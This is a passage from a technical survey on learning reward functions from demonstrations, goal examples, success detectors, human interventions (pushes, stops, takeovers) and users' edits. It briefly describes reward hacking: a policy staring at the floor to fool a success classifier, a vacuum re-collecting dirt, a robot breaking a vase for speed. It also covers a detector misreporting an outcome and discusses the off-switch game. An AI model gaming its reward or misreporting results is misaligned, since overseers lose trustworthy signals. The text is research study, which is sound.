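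There is less evidence from human players. When T-REX learned from novices' play that was ranked correctly, it clearly beat the best human in three of five games. In another test, crowd workers ranked the AI players' games from video. They ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of eight games. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

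The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to outdo its teacher. The gap between the teacher and the best possible policy has to exceed

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2 \, \|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the reward error is multiplied by 200. So the guarantee applies mainly to poor teachers, since with a good teacher it holds only if the errors are small.

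Later work kept the idea, but mainly as a way to start training. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses noisy copies of human demonstrations to pre-train a system that then learns from comparisons. It runs the copies in a learned simulation, so no real robot has to move at random.

### A written answer as a demonstration

For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and an answer that a person has written is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate such answers. It adjusts the policy π to make each token y_t of the human answer more probable, given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

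$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The model learns which words people tend to choose in which contexts, but it doesn't learn a reward function. Suppose someone answers the question about South Africa's president with "Cyril Ramaphosa, but check a recent source". Fine-tuning treats the surname and the word "recent" the same way, although changing the surname would make the answer false and changing "recent" to "reliable" would do no harm. The model also gets no feedback on its own answers. Once it has written a wrong name, it has to continue from a context that no human answer contained.

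The same data can also be used to infer reward. It is reasonable to assume that the human answer is better than most of what the language model would have written before training. Assuming that it is better than every possible answer would be too strong, because the writer had limited time and considered only a few of the roughly 10⁹⁴ twenty-token answers that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows. An engineer can then train a reward model to score the human answers above the language model's own. This reward model can score answers that nobody has written, so the language model can learn from its own attempts. However, the reward model may learn to recognise human style instead of quality, especially once the language model writes about as well as the people do.

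Other methods infer the reward from demonstrations alone. One is a Bayesian method developed for control tasks. According to Baur and colleagues, Cai and colleagues scaled it to transformer-based reward models for language in 2025.

### When people show only the result

People can often show what they want without showing how to get there. They might give a robot photographs of a made bed as goal examples and leave it to work out the movements. The simplest way to use goal examples is to train a success classifier, a network that takes a state, such as a camera image, and outputs the probability that the state shows success. The engineer trains it on the goal examples and some examples of failure, then uses its output as the reward.

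The hard part is choosing the failure examples. Suppose the goal examples show a tidy room and the failures come from a robot moving at random through a messy one. The classifier might learn to associate tidiness with bare carpet. While exploring during training, a policy may eventually point the camera straight at the floor. The failure examples didn't include that view, so the classifier scores it highly and the policy learns to repeat it.

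Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed using the policy's own states as the failures. Their method, VICE, alternates between two steps. It trains a classifier D to separate the goal examples from whatever the policy is currently doing, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

It then improves the policy against the updated classifier. If the policy starts to stare at the carpet, those images become failures in the next round and the trick stops working. The classifier has a fixed form that includes the policy's own probability of choosing each action:

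$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s,a) − log π(a | s). The network p learns what success looks like, and the −log π(a | s) term rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

Fu and colleagues also ask when the success has to happen. In their framework, a full demonstration assumes success at every step, while a goal example can mean success at least once. The probability of success from now on is then

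$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{now}} + (1 - p_{\text{now}}) \, P(\text{success later})$$

Counting only the first success helps prevent a well-known form of reward hacking, in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt dumps it out and collects it again.

The experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier that had been trained using states from a random policy as failures. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. When the robot only had to succeed once, training with the fixed classifier left it 3.9 metres from the goal on average, further away than it had started. With VICE, it ended 0.6 metres away. VICE also beat a reward that correctly indicated whether the robot had reached the goal region, which left it 1.0 metre away, probably because that reward stays at zero until the robot arrives, while VICE's reward rises along the way. But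 VICE needed a lot of examples: 500 for this task, and 10,000 for a robot arm that had to push an object using camera images.

Another remedy is to learn the probability of future success directly. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier C to output 1 for goal examples. For every other state, the target depends on what happened next:

$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w}, \qquad w = \frac{C(s', a')}{1 - C(s', a')}$$

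Here w is the odds the classifier gives to the next state and action. The formula sets the odds of the current state to γ times those of the next one. If γ is 0.9 and a state has odds of 1, the state before it should have odds of 0.9, and the state ten steps before it should have odds of about 0.35. The policy chooses the actions that lead to the highest odds. In principle, this also deals with the carpet trick. If a robot keeps staring at the floor, the same view follows at every step, so the odds of that view have to equal 0.9 times themselves, which is only possible if they are zero. In practice, a neural network's estimate may take a long time to reach zero.

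Goal examples also give no information about how to reach the goal. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) notes that a picture of a loaded dishwasher does not show the long series of actions needed to load it. Its method therefore also uses examples of simpler auxiliary tasks, which the robot practises while learning the main one.

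Recent papers still use both success classifiers and success probabilities. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 when its output exceeds 0.85. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns the probability of success at each moment by working backwards from how attempts of mixed quality ended.

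### How often success detectors are wrong

Since about 2023, engineers have increasingly replaced hand-trained classifiers with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt and classifies the attempt as a success or failure, so nobody has to collect goal examples.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly. The test didn't include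 the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

All five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored lower than their general-purpose base models, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled every attempt a failure except two of the successes.

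When the evidence was unclear, the strongest open model in the test tended to label the attempt a success. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's written reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since it accompanied the model's wrong answers more than its right ones. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised Gemini's score by a little over two points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

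Other tests give a more mixed picture:

- *OSCAR* (2026) found the opposite bias in GPT-5, which agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 clips. It accepted only 10% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.
- *RoboReward* (2026) asked models to rate attempts from 1 to 5. Its own model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. The Gemini model gave 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and 2 to one that had opened it.
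- *TOPReward* (2026) reads the probabilities that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to its possible answers. On 279 attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 96.5% of the time.

The last figure looks much better than FailBench's, but it measures how well the scores rank attempts, which doesn't require a threshold between success and failure. The attempts also came from one dataset. Training a real robot arm with the same project's scores raised the arm's score for putting a toy car in a box from 1 to 3 out of 10, while plain imitation reached 2.

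Even a fairly accurate success detector can give most of its rewards to failures early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts and GPT-5 judges them with the error rates from *OSCAR*. GPT-5 would reward 33 of the successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so about three quarters of the rewards would go to failures. Training may make this worse, because the policy will repeat whatever kind of failure the detector rewards.

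### A tidy room and a broken vase

Even a perfect success detector would miss some of what people care about. Suppose the owner gives the robot photographs of tidy rooms, and a vase stands between the robot and the last toy on the floor. The robot can go around the vase and finish in 6 steps, or knock it over, push the pieces under the sofa and finish in 4. If none of the photographs shows a vase, both results match them equally well. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learner that estimates future success values the quick way at 0.66 and the careful way at 0.53, so it breaks the vase. More photographs of the same kind won't help, because they don't show how the room became tidy.

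Photographs of this particular room with the vase in place might help. A fixed classifier could still ignore the vase, since a clear floor is enough to separate these photographs from pictures of a mess. VICE should do better, because once the robot has broken the vase, its own examples of a tidy room without the vase are labeled as failures, and the missing vase is the most obvious difference left. But the robot has to break a vase to learn this. The classifier would also pick up any other consistent difference, such as the daylight in the owner's photographs, and it would still count it as success if the robot broke the vase and replaced it with an identical one.

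A demonstration provides the missing evidence if the person walks around the vase. As with the rug, choosing the longer path indicates that breaking the vase is at least as bad as taking two extra steps. But like the driver who never leaves the lane, the person gives almost no evidence of how much worse it is.

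## What does it mean when a person corrects, takes over or stops the system?

The owner of the vase could also stay in the room and watch. If the robot heads for the vase, they can push its arm aside, take over the controls or hit the off switch. Each of these is an intervention, a human act that changes what a running system does. Interventions happen in situations that the robot's mistakes have led to, where demonstrations give the least evidence. But they are harder to interpret, because the robot has to work out which part of its behaviour the person objected to and what it means that the person did nothing the rest of the time.

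### A push on the arm

Engineers have long built robot arms that give way when someone pushes them and then return to the planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. The person pushes the arm down, but it rises again when they let go, so they have to keep pushing until the task is over. The researchers argue that the push is evidence that the robot's reward function was wrong, and that the robot should correct the function while it is still carrying the mug.

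A push is a force at one moment, whereas the reward function scores whole paths. The robot therefore estimates the path the person wanted:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here ξ_R is the planned path and U is the push, which is zero at every moment except the present one. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the path, and μ sets how far the path bends. The robot then assumes that people tend to choose pushes whose bent paths have a high reward, less a cost for the effort:

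$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \propto \exp\big(w \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda \, \|\xi_H - \xi_R\|^2\big)$$

As before, w is the list of feature weights and Φ(ξ) adds up the features over the path. An exact calculation would be too slow for a moving arm, but after some approximations the most probable weights follow a simple rule:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The weights move toward the features of the bent path, and α sets the size of the step. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

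Suppose the planned path keeps the mug 60 cm above the table for 20 time steps, so its heights add up to 12 metres. A push bends the path down by 5 cm on average, reducing the total to 11 metres. If α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.1, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. But if the bent path also passes 5 cm closer to a laptop at every step, the weight on distance from the laptop falls by 0.1 too, even if the person never thought about the laptop. Because the robot keeps a single best guess instead of a range of beliefs, an accidental knock changes the weights as much as a deliberate push of the same size.

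Jeon and colleagues point out that a push gives no evidence about the goal, because every path bent by a push still ends there. The same is true of the comparison of two paths in the rug example.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that started each task with the wrong reward function. In one task it tilted a cup that it should have kept upright, in another it carried the cup too far above the table, and in the third it moved over a laptop. Participants had to correct it with as little pushing as possible. In all three tasks, they used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original path. This is good evidence that the method saves effort, but weaker evidence that the arm can discover what people want, because the researchers chose the right behaviour, showed it to the participants beforehand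 and gave the robot the relevant features.

### When people decide to correct

Methods like this one assume that people correct a robot when it is about to make a mistake and leave it alone otherwise. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 60 participants. Each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could push the arm toward a different hole at any time. The robot's planned motion would have succeeded in 75% of the trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied legibility, meaning how early an observer can tell where the arm is going. Some participants saw short, efficient motions, some saw motions that exaggerated the direction of the target, and others saw motions that initially headed for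 the wrong place.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore miss more of its errors. The opposite happened.

| | Robot that would succeed in 25% of trials | Robot that would succeed in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time to the first correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
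| Path still to travel at that point, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in as soon as something seems wrong, but give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. The same deviation from the best path can therefore prompt a push if the robot is competent but not if it is clumsy. Legibility didn't significantly change how accurately people predicted failures, but the study had only ten participants in each combination of conditions and could easily have missed an effect.

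The study also supports the common assumption that people who push harder tend to place the arm more precisely, but the correlation was weak. With the clumsy robot, it was significantly weaker for legible motions than for short, efficient ones. A hard push is therefore poor evidence that the person knew exactly where the arm should go.

### What a stop rules out

A stop contains less information than a push because it gives no direction. Formal work on learning from stops starts with the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The robot has one action, and the person can either allow it or switch the robot off, which earns nothing. Suppose the action is worth 4 or −1, and the robot considers both equally likely. If it acts without asking, it earns 1.5 on average. If it defers to a person who always chooses correctly, it earns 2, because that person blocks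 the harmful action. It still earns 1.83 with a person whose β is 1, but only 0.75 with one who chooses at random. So a robot that is unsure of its reward function has a reason to leave its off switch working, provided the person is a good enough judge.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot in motion, which either halts on the spot or carries on. In the rug example, suppose the robot is about to cross and the owner stops it after two steps, before it reaches the rug. The halted path earns −2 under every hypothesis. Carrying on would have earned 4 if the rug is harmless (A) and −1 if crossing it costs 5 (B). With β at 1,

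$$P(\text{stop} \mid A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4 - (-2)}} \approx 0.0025, \qquad P(\text{stop} \mid B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1 - (-2)}} \approx 0.269$$

If the owner stops the robot, the probability it assigns to B rises from 50% to 99.1%. If the owner lets it carry on, that probability falls only to 42.3%. A stop is much stronger evidence here than the lack of one because stops are rare under both hypotheses but about a hundred times rarer under A.

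Under B, the stop was a mistake, because finishing the trip would have earned −1, while standing in the middle of the room earned −2. The robot could also consider a third possibility, C, that the goal is worthless. Under C, carrying on would have earned −9, so an owner would almost certainly have stopped it. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three, it ends up 79% sure of C and 21% sure of B. It has learned that the planned path was bad, but not that the owner would have been happy with the path around the rug.

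### When the stop comes

The calculation above ignores the time at which the owner hit the switch. Baur and colleagues build a likelihood for the timing. They first measure how bad each action was, as the difference between the best total reward still available before it and the best total still available after it:

$$\Delta_R(s,a) = \max_b Q_R(s,b) - Q_R(s,a)$$

The probability that the person stops the robot at step τ, if they haven't done so already, depends on all the mistakes so far:

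$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t} \, \Delta_R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

A larger λ represents a less patient person. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the person forgets earlier mistakes. To get the probability of a stop at step τ, one multiplies h(τ) by the probability that the person let all the earlier steps pass:

$$P(\text{stop at } \tau \mid R) = h(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau - 1} \big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

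Suppose a robot makes a mistake of size 1 at every step, λ is 0.1 and the person forgets nothing (ρ = 1). The probability of a stop is 10% at the first step, 18% at the second and 26% at the third. If the person forgets half of each mistake by the next step (ρ = 0.5), the probability never rises above 18%. If the robot makes only one mistake and then behaves perfectly, a person who forgets nothing still has a 10% chance of stopping it at every later step. The model can therefore explain a stop that comes some time after the mistake that caused it.

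If the recording ends without a stop, it shows only that the person's patience lasted at least that long. The likelihood is then the product of 1 − h(t) over all the steps. If ρ is 1, there is a 55% chance that the person lets three mistakes of size 1 pass without stopping the robot, so three steps without a stop would lower the probability the robot assigns to their being mistakes from 50% to 35%.

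The model fits less well when people stop a robot to prevent something. Q_R is calculated as if the robot will act as well as possible from the next step on. A car that is speeding toward a cliff but can still brake has therefore made almost no mistake, and the model predicts that its passenger probably won't stop it. Jeon and colleagues' version handles this case better because it compares the halt with what the robot was actually going to do. Baur and colleagues simulated all their stops, so their experiments can't show which version describes people better.

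*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a more general description, allowing any rule that gives a probability of intervention for each state and action. Its theory requires this probability to depend only on the current state and action. A person with slow reactions violates this requirement because they respond to what the robot did a moment ago, so the paper's experiments also include delayed interventions.

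### Four ways to learn from a takeover

In a takeover, the person also shows what to do instead. Suppose a self-driving car drifts toward a row of parked cars for ten seconds, and the driver then grabs the wheel and steers left for three. Methods differ in which of these thirteen seconds they use and what they infer from them.

HG-DAgger, from 2019, assumes that the driver's actions are right and trains the policy to copy them. This improves on copying ordinary demonstrations because the driver takes over from positions the policy reached through its own errors. But Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, note that HG-DAgger does not use the robot's own driving. The policy learns how to get away from parked cars but gets no signal that it should not have drifted toward them.

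Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also learns from the ten seconds before the takeover. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the method treats states as good, meaning good enough for the driver to accept, as long as nobody intervenes. Bad states begin shortly before the takeover and end shortly before the driver hands back control. The engineer has to decide how long "shortly" is, because too short a window labels the last part of the drift as acceptable, and too long a window labels acceptable driving as bad.

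*RLIF* (2023) treats a takeover as a negative reward and gives no reward otherwise. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to the actions that led there. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the takeover has a value of −0.59. This means no engineer has to choose how far back to assign blame. The driver has to notice when something is wrong, but doesn't have to drive well. In the simulated experiments, the teacher takes over with some probability when its own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set amount. The baseline is a teacher who takes over at random, so the timing contains no information about the task. Because people may follow neither pattern, the researchers also had a human expert supervise a real robot that inserted pegs. The approach has a weakness if people tolerate idleness, because a car that never moves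 would then get a perfect score.

Proxy value propagation (2023) treats the takeover as a preference for the driver's action over the robot's. Its successor, which Peng and colleagues tested on real robots, trains a network Q to give the driver's action a_h a value of B and the overridden action a_n a value of −B, by minimising

$$|Q(s, a_h) - B|^2 + |Q(s, a_n) + B|^2$$

In states where nobody intervened, the value of an action should equal γ times the value of the best next action, with no reward added, so values spread to these states from the takeovers. Taken literally, this rule doesn't penalize the drift, because the best action after it is the driver's, which gives the step just before the takeover a value close to B.

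| Method | The person's actions | The robot's actions before the takeover | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | right | no inference | no inference |
| Expert Intervention Learning | right | bad, within a window | good enough |
| RLIF | may be imperfect | bad, less so further back | no penalty |
| Proxy value propagation | better than the overridden action | depends on what came next | depends on what came next |

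Peng and colleagues' method also includes a term for copying the person. It trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch within 15 minutes, without a reward function. One task was to drive forward using raw camera and depth images and brake when a person jumped in front of the robot. The other was to follow a person at a certain distance. Both tasks are simple, and the supervisor could do them perfectly well by remote control, so they favour any method that assumes the person's actions are good.

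### Was the mistake before the takeover or after it?

A driver who takes over early prevents the accident, so the policy never visits the most dangerous states and learns nothing about them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by also training the policy on predicted states. A screen shows the driver where the car would be over the next second if it repeated its current action. If the driver takes over, the method assumes that their action would also have been better than the car's in the first L of those predicted states. It trains the policy to prefer the driver's action in those L states and to copy the actions the driver actually took.

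The choice of L is a compromise. A longer projection covers more of the dangerous states, but steering left now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap in total reward between the person and the policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how often the projected preferences are wrong, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits. A larger L increases δ_pref and reduces δ_dist. In the driving simulator, four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

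With a real person as supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the resulting policy reached its destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation and 1% for Expert Intervention Learning. The person also drove less, taking 29% of the steps, compared with 49% and 69% for the other two methods. The Expert Intervention Learning results suggest that "silence means good enough" can be a poor rule in heavy traffic, though Cai and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may not have found their best settings. With a simulated supervisor, their own method succeeded in 81% of drives. This fell to 42% when they kept only the copying and to 4% when they kept only the preferences.

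All these experiments took place in simulation. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that forward projection fails on a real electric wheelchair because the user reacts late and the heavy chair takes time to respond. Their chair averaged about one metre per second, so a one-second delay puts the takeover about a metre past the spot that prompted it. They therefore work backward, using the takeover to correct what the policy planned during the four seconds before it. The software derives a reference path from the path the user drove after taking over, then draws a smooth curve onto it from the position of each camera image recorded in those four seconds. The policy learns to prefer each curve to what it had planned at the time.

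Huang and colleagues first trained the model on 170 hours of driving by delivery robots and about three hours of human wheelchair driving. They then trained it on 1,117 takeovers by one user, which included less than half an hour of user-controlled driving in total. On a 1.6 km pavement route, takeovers fell from 55 before this last stage to 28 after it.

The backward assignment seems to matter. Before the last stage of training, the model's predicted positions on held-out takeovers were off by 17 cm on average. Training on the takeovers without the added curves increased the error to 21 cm, and training with them reduced it to 16 cm. But Huang and colleagues did not try forward projection on the wheelchair, so they have not shown that it would do worse.

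The headline result is also less certain than it looks. It compares one fully recorded trip per model version, with the same user. On a different route of 1.9 km, the improved model needed 80 takeovers, or one every 24 metres. Nearly all of the headline reduction came from corrections to the left, which fell from 38 to 15, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. That pattern would also fit a model that had simply been drifting to the right.

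The two methods conflict less than they seem to, because the person intervenes at different times. Cai and colleagues' supervisor sees a forecast and can take over before anything has gone wrong, so the states worth learning about are still ahead. The wheelchair user notices the problem after it has begun, so the states worth learning about have already passed. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies can easily teach the robot to avoid the wrong states.

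### How much silence is worth

A person supervising a robot rarely intervenes, so small errors in how the robot interprets silence add up. In the rug example, one crossing without a stop lowers the robot's belief in B from 50% to 42%, and ten such crossings lower it to 4%. If the owner was asleep the whole time, the robot has become 96% sure that the rug is harmless without any evidence.

An owner's inattention weakens the evidence from silence but not from a stop. If the owner watches only half the time, the probability of a stop halves under both A and B. The ratio between them stays the same, so a stop still raises the belief in B to 99%, but silence now lowers it only to 46%. Nervousness weakens the evidence from a stop. If there is also a 5% chance that a nervous owner hits the switch whatever the robot is doing, a stop raises the belief in B only to 85%. A robot that assumes its owner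 is calm and attentive will therefore infer too much from a distracted owner's silence or an anxious owner's stops.

*MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods on these grounds. Some of them learn from silence, but they use rules of thumb to decide how much weight to give it, and none models why the person chose not to intervene. MILE's own method includes a model of when people intervene. Such a model can help only if it includes the right causes, and the study of the shape-sorting arm shows that the robot's record is one of them. Of the 64 trials with the clumsy robot, 48 were heading for failure. At the miss rates in the table, people would have stayed silent in about 5 of these and in about 16 good trials, so roughly a quarter of their silences would have missed a failure. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%.

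Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and advise engineers to be more wary of silence when the robot is competent. They base this on uncorrected trials, of which they report that 7.1% were heading for failure with the competent robot and 4.1% with the clumsy one. These figures are hard to reconcile with their own miss rates and the study's design, so the evidence for their advice is uncertain.

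Some interventions have nothing to do with what the person wants from the policy. Huang and colleagues initially attributed 34% of wheelchair takeovers to execution errors, in which the model planned a good path but the chair failed to follow it. Learning from these would have taught the model to change plans that were already right. Correcting for the chair's drift reduced the share to 10%. The researchers also left out takeovers at junctions and crossings, where the user may have taken over only to press the pedestrian-light button.

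Differing expectations also make it harder to interpret the most common measure of success in this work, how rarely people intervene. If people step in sooner when a robot is usually right, takeovers will fall more slowly than mistakes. If they have learned to tolerate a clumsy robot, few takeovers may mean only that they no longer expect better.

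## What can a model learn from users' edits and replies?

People also intervene when a model writes text. Someone who asks a writing assistant for an email usually reads the draft, changes what is wrong and sends it. In a chat window, where they can't change the answer, they may complain about it or ask again. Like a driver who grabs the wheel, they are trying to get something done, but their edits and replies also provide evidence of what they want.

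### Three readings of one email

Suppose the assistant drafts this email:

> Dear Anna, I hope you are well. The meeting is on Tuesday at 3. Kind regards, Tom

Tom changes it and sends this:

> Hi Anna, the meeting is on Thursday at 3. Tom

The usual measure of such a change is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Counted in words, the distance here is 9, made up of two substitutions ("Hi" for "Dear" and "Thursday" for "Tuesday") and seven deletions.

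*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to learn from an edit. The first treats the edited email as a demonstration and fine-tunes the model to write it. The model trains on every word Tom sent, but this method ignores the draft, so it gives "Thursday" no more weight than "Anna".

The second treats the edit as a comparison in which the edited email beats the draft. This uses both texts but combines all of Tom's changes into a single preference, so it doesn't show whether changing the day mattered more than changing the greeting.

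The third uses the distance as a penalty. A network learns to predict the penalty for any draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to write drafts with a low predicted penalty. The penalty reflects the size of the change but not its content, and it measures Tom's effort instead of the harm he prevented. The wrong day, which would have sent Anna to an empty room, adds only 1 to the penalty, while "I hope you are well" adds 5.

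The three readings differ more when Tom is less thorough. The table applies to software that records only the draft and the final text. It counts a draft with no recorded changes as unedited.

| What Tom does | As a demonstration | As a comparison | As a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the day | teaches the model to write "I hope you are well" | the right day is better | 1 |
| Cuts the pleasantries but misses the wrong day | teaches the model to write "Tuesday" | the short version is better | 8 |
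| Sends the draft unchanged | teaches the model to write the draft | no evidence | 0 |
| Gives up and writes his own email elsewhere | teaches the model to write the draft | no evidence | 0 |

### Which reading works best?

Misra and colleagues start from an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who asked for x and received y turns it into y′, and let π* be the best policy. They assume that

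$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If an edited text y′ is three times as probable as the draft y under the best policy, users are three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. The probability that the edited text is preferred to the draft then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the negative expected edit cost as the reward. This justifies treating edits as ordinary comparisons, even though the user wrote one of the two texts.

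Learning from edits as demonstrations works well only if people edit thoroughly. Suppose a user has at least a 20% chance of turning any draft into the ideal email. The edited emails are then at least 20% closer to the ideal than the drafts, but up to 80% of the gap may remain, and collecting more emails won't close it. Learning from comparisons between drafts and edits avoids this problem because the edit only has to be better than the draft. However, the drafts and edits must cover the kinds of text the trained model might write.

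Misra and colleagues tested these predictions by using a language model to simulate users with hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A strong user edited each draft to satisfy the whole preference, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some randomly chosen parts. The table shows how much a strong user then had to edit the trained model's drafts, as a fraction of their length.

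| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, demonstrations helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Comparisons did better on emails but made the summaries worse when the edits came from a strong user. Models trained on comparisons, with or without demonstrations, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

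The last row uses the edit cost. An algorithm tries the trained models on incoming requests and increasingly picks those whose drafts need the fewest edits. Misra and colleagues emphasise that this had the best worst-case result, but the margin over training on both at once was tiny. They didn't test reinforcement learning on the edit cost because it was hard to implement, so the experiments can't show how well the third reading works on its own.

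The weak user may also be easier to learn from than a real person. It picks at random, so every part of the preference shows up in some of its edits. A real Tom may fix greetings every time but never reorganise a muddled argument, because that takes too long. His edits would then never show that he wanted a clearer argument, however many the software collected.

### Putting the preference into words

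In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduce CIPHER, a method that learns from edits without changing the model's weights. It prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains an edit. For Tom's email, this might be "informal and short, with no pleasantries". The software stores the description with the original request. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past requests, has the language model merge them and adds the result to the prompt. If the user changes little or nothing, it stores the description it has just used. Tom can also read and correct the description, which he can't do with a network's weights.

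Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The user's preference depended on the type of document, which CIPHER had to infer. The best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER still had much room to improve on summaries. A rival method that learned one preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning did, presumably because it applied the wrong style to most of them.

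In a small check with real people, three participants edited 20 outputs, and CIPHER's needed about twice as many changes as those of the assistant that knew the preferences. The researchers told the participants which preference to apply, so the check tested whether people and GPT-4 edit similarly when given the same instructions, not whether the method can discover what someone wants.

### When acceptance is the reward

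Code editors collect a simpler signal when a programmer accepts a suggested change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

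$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The method needs feedback on the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer.

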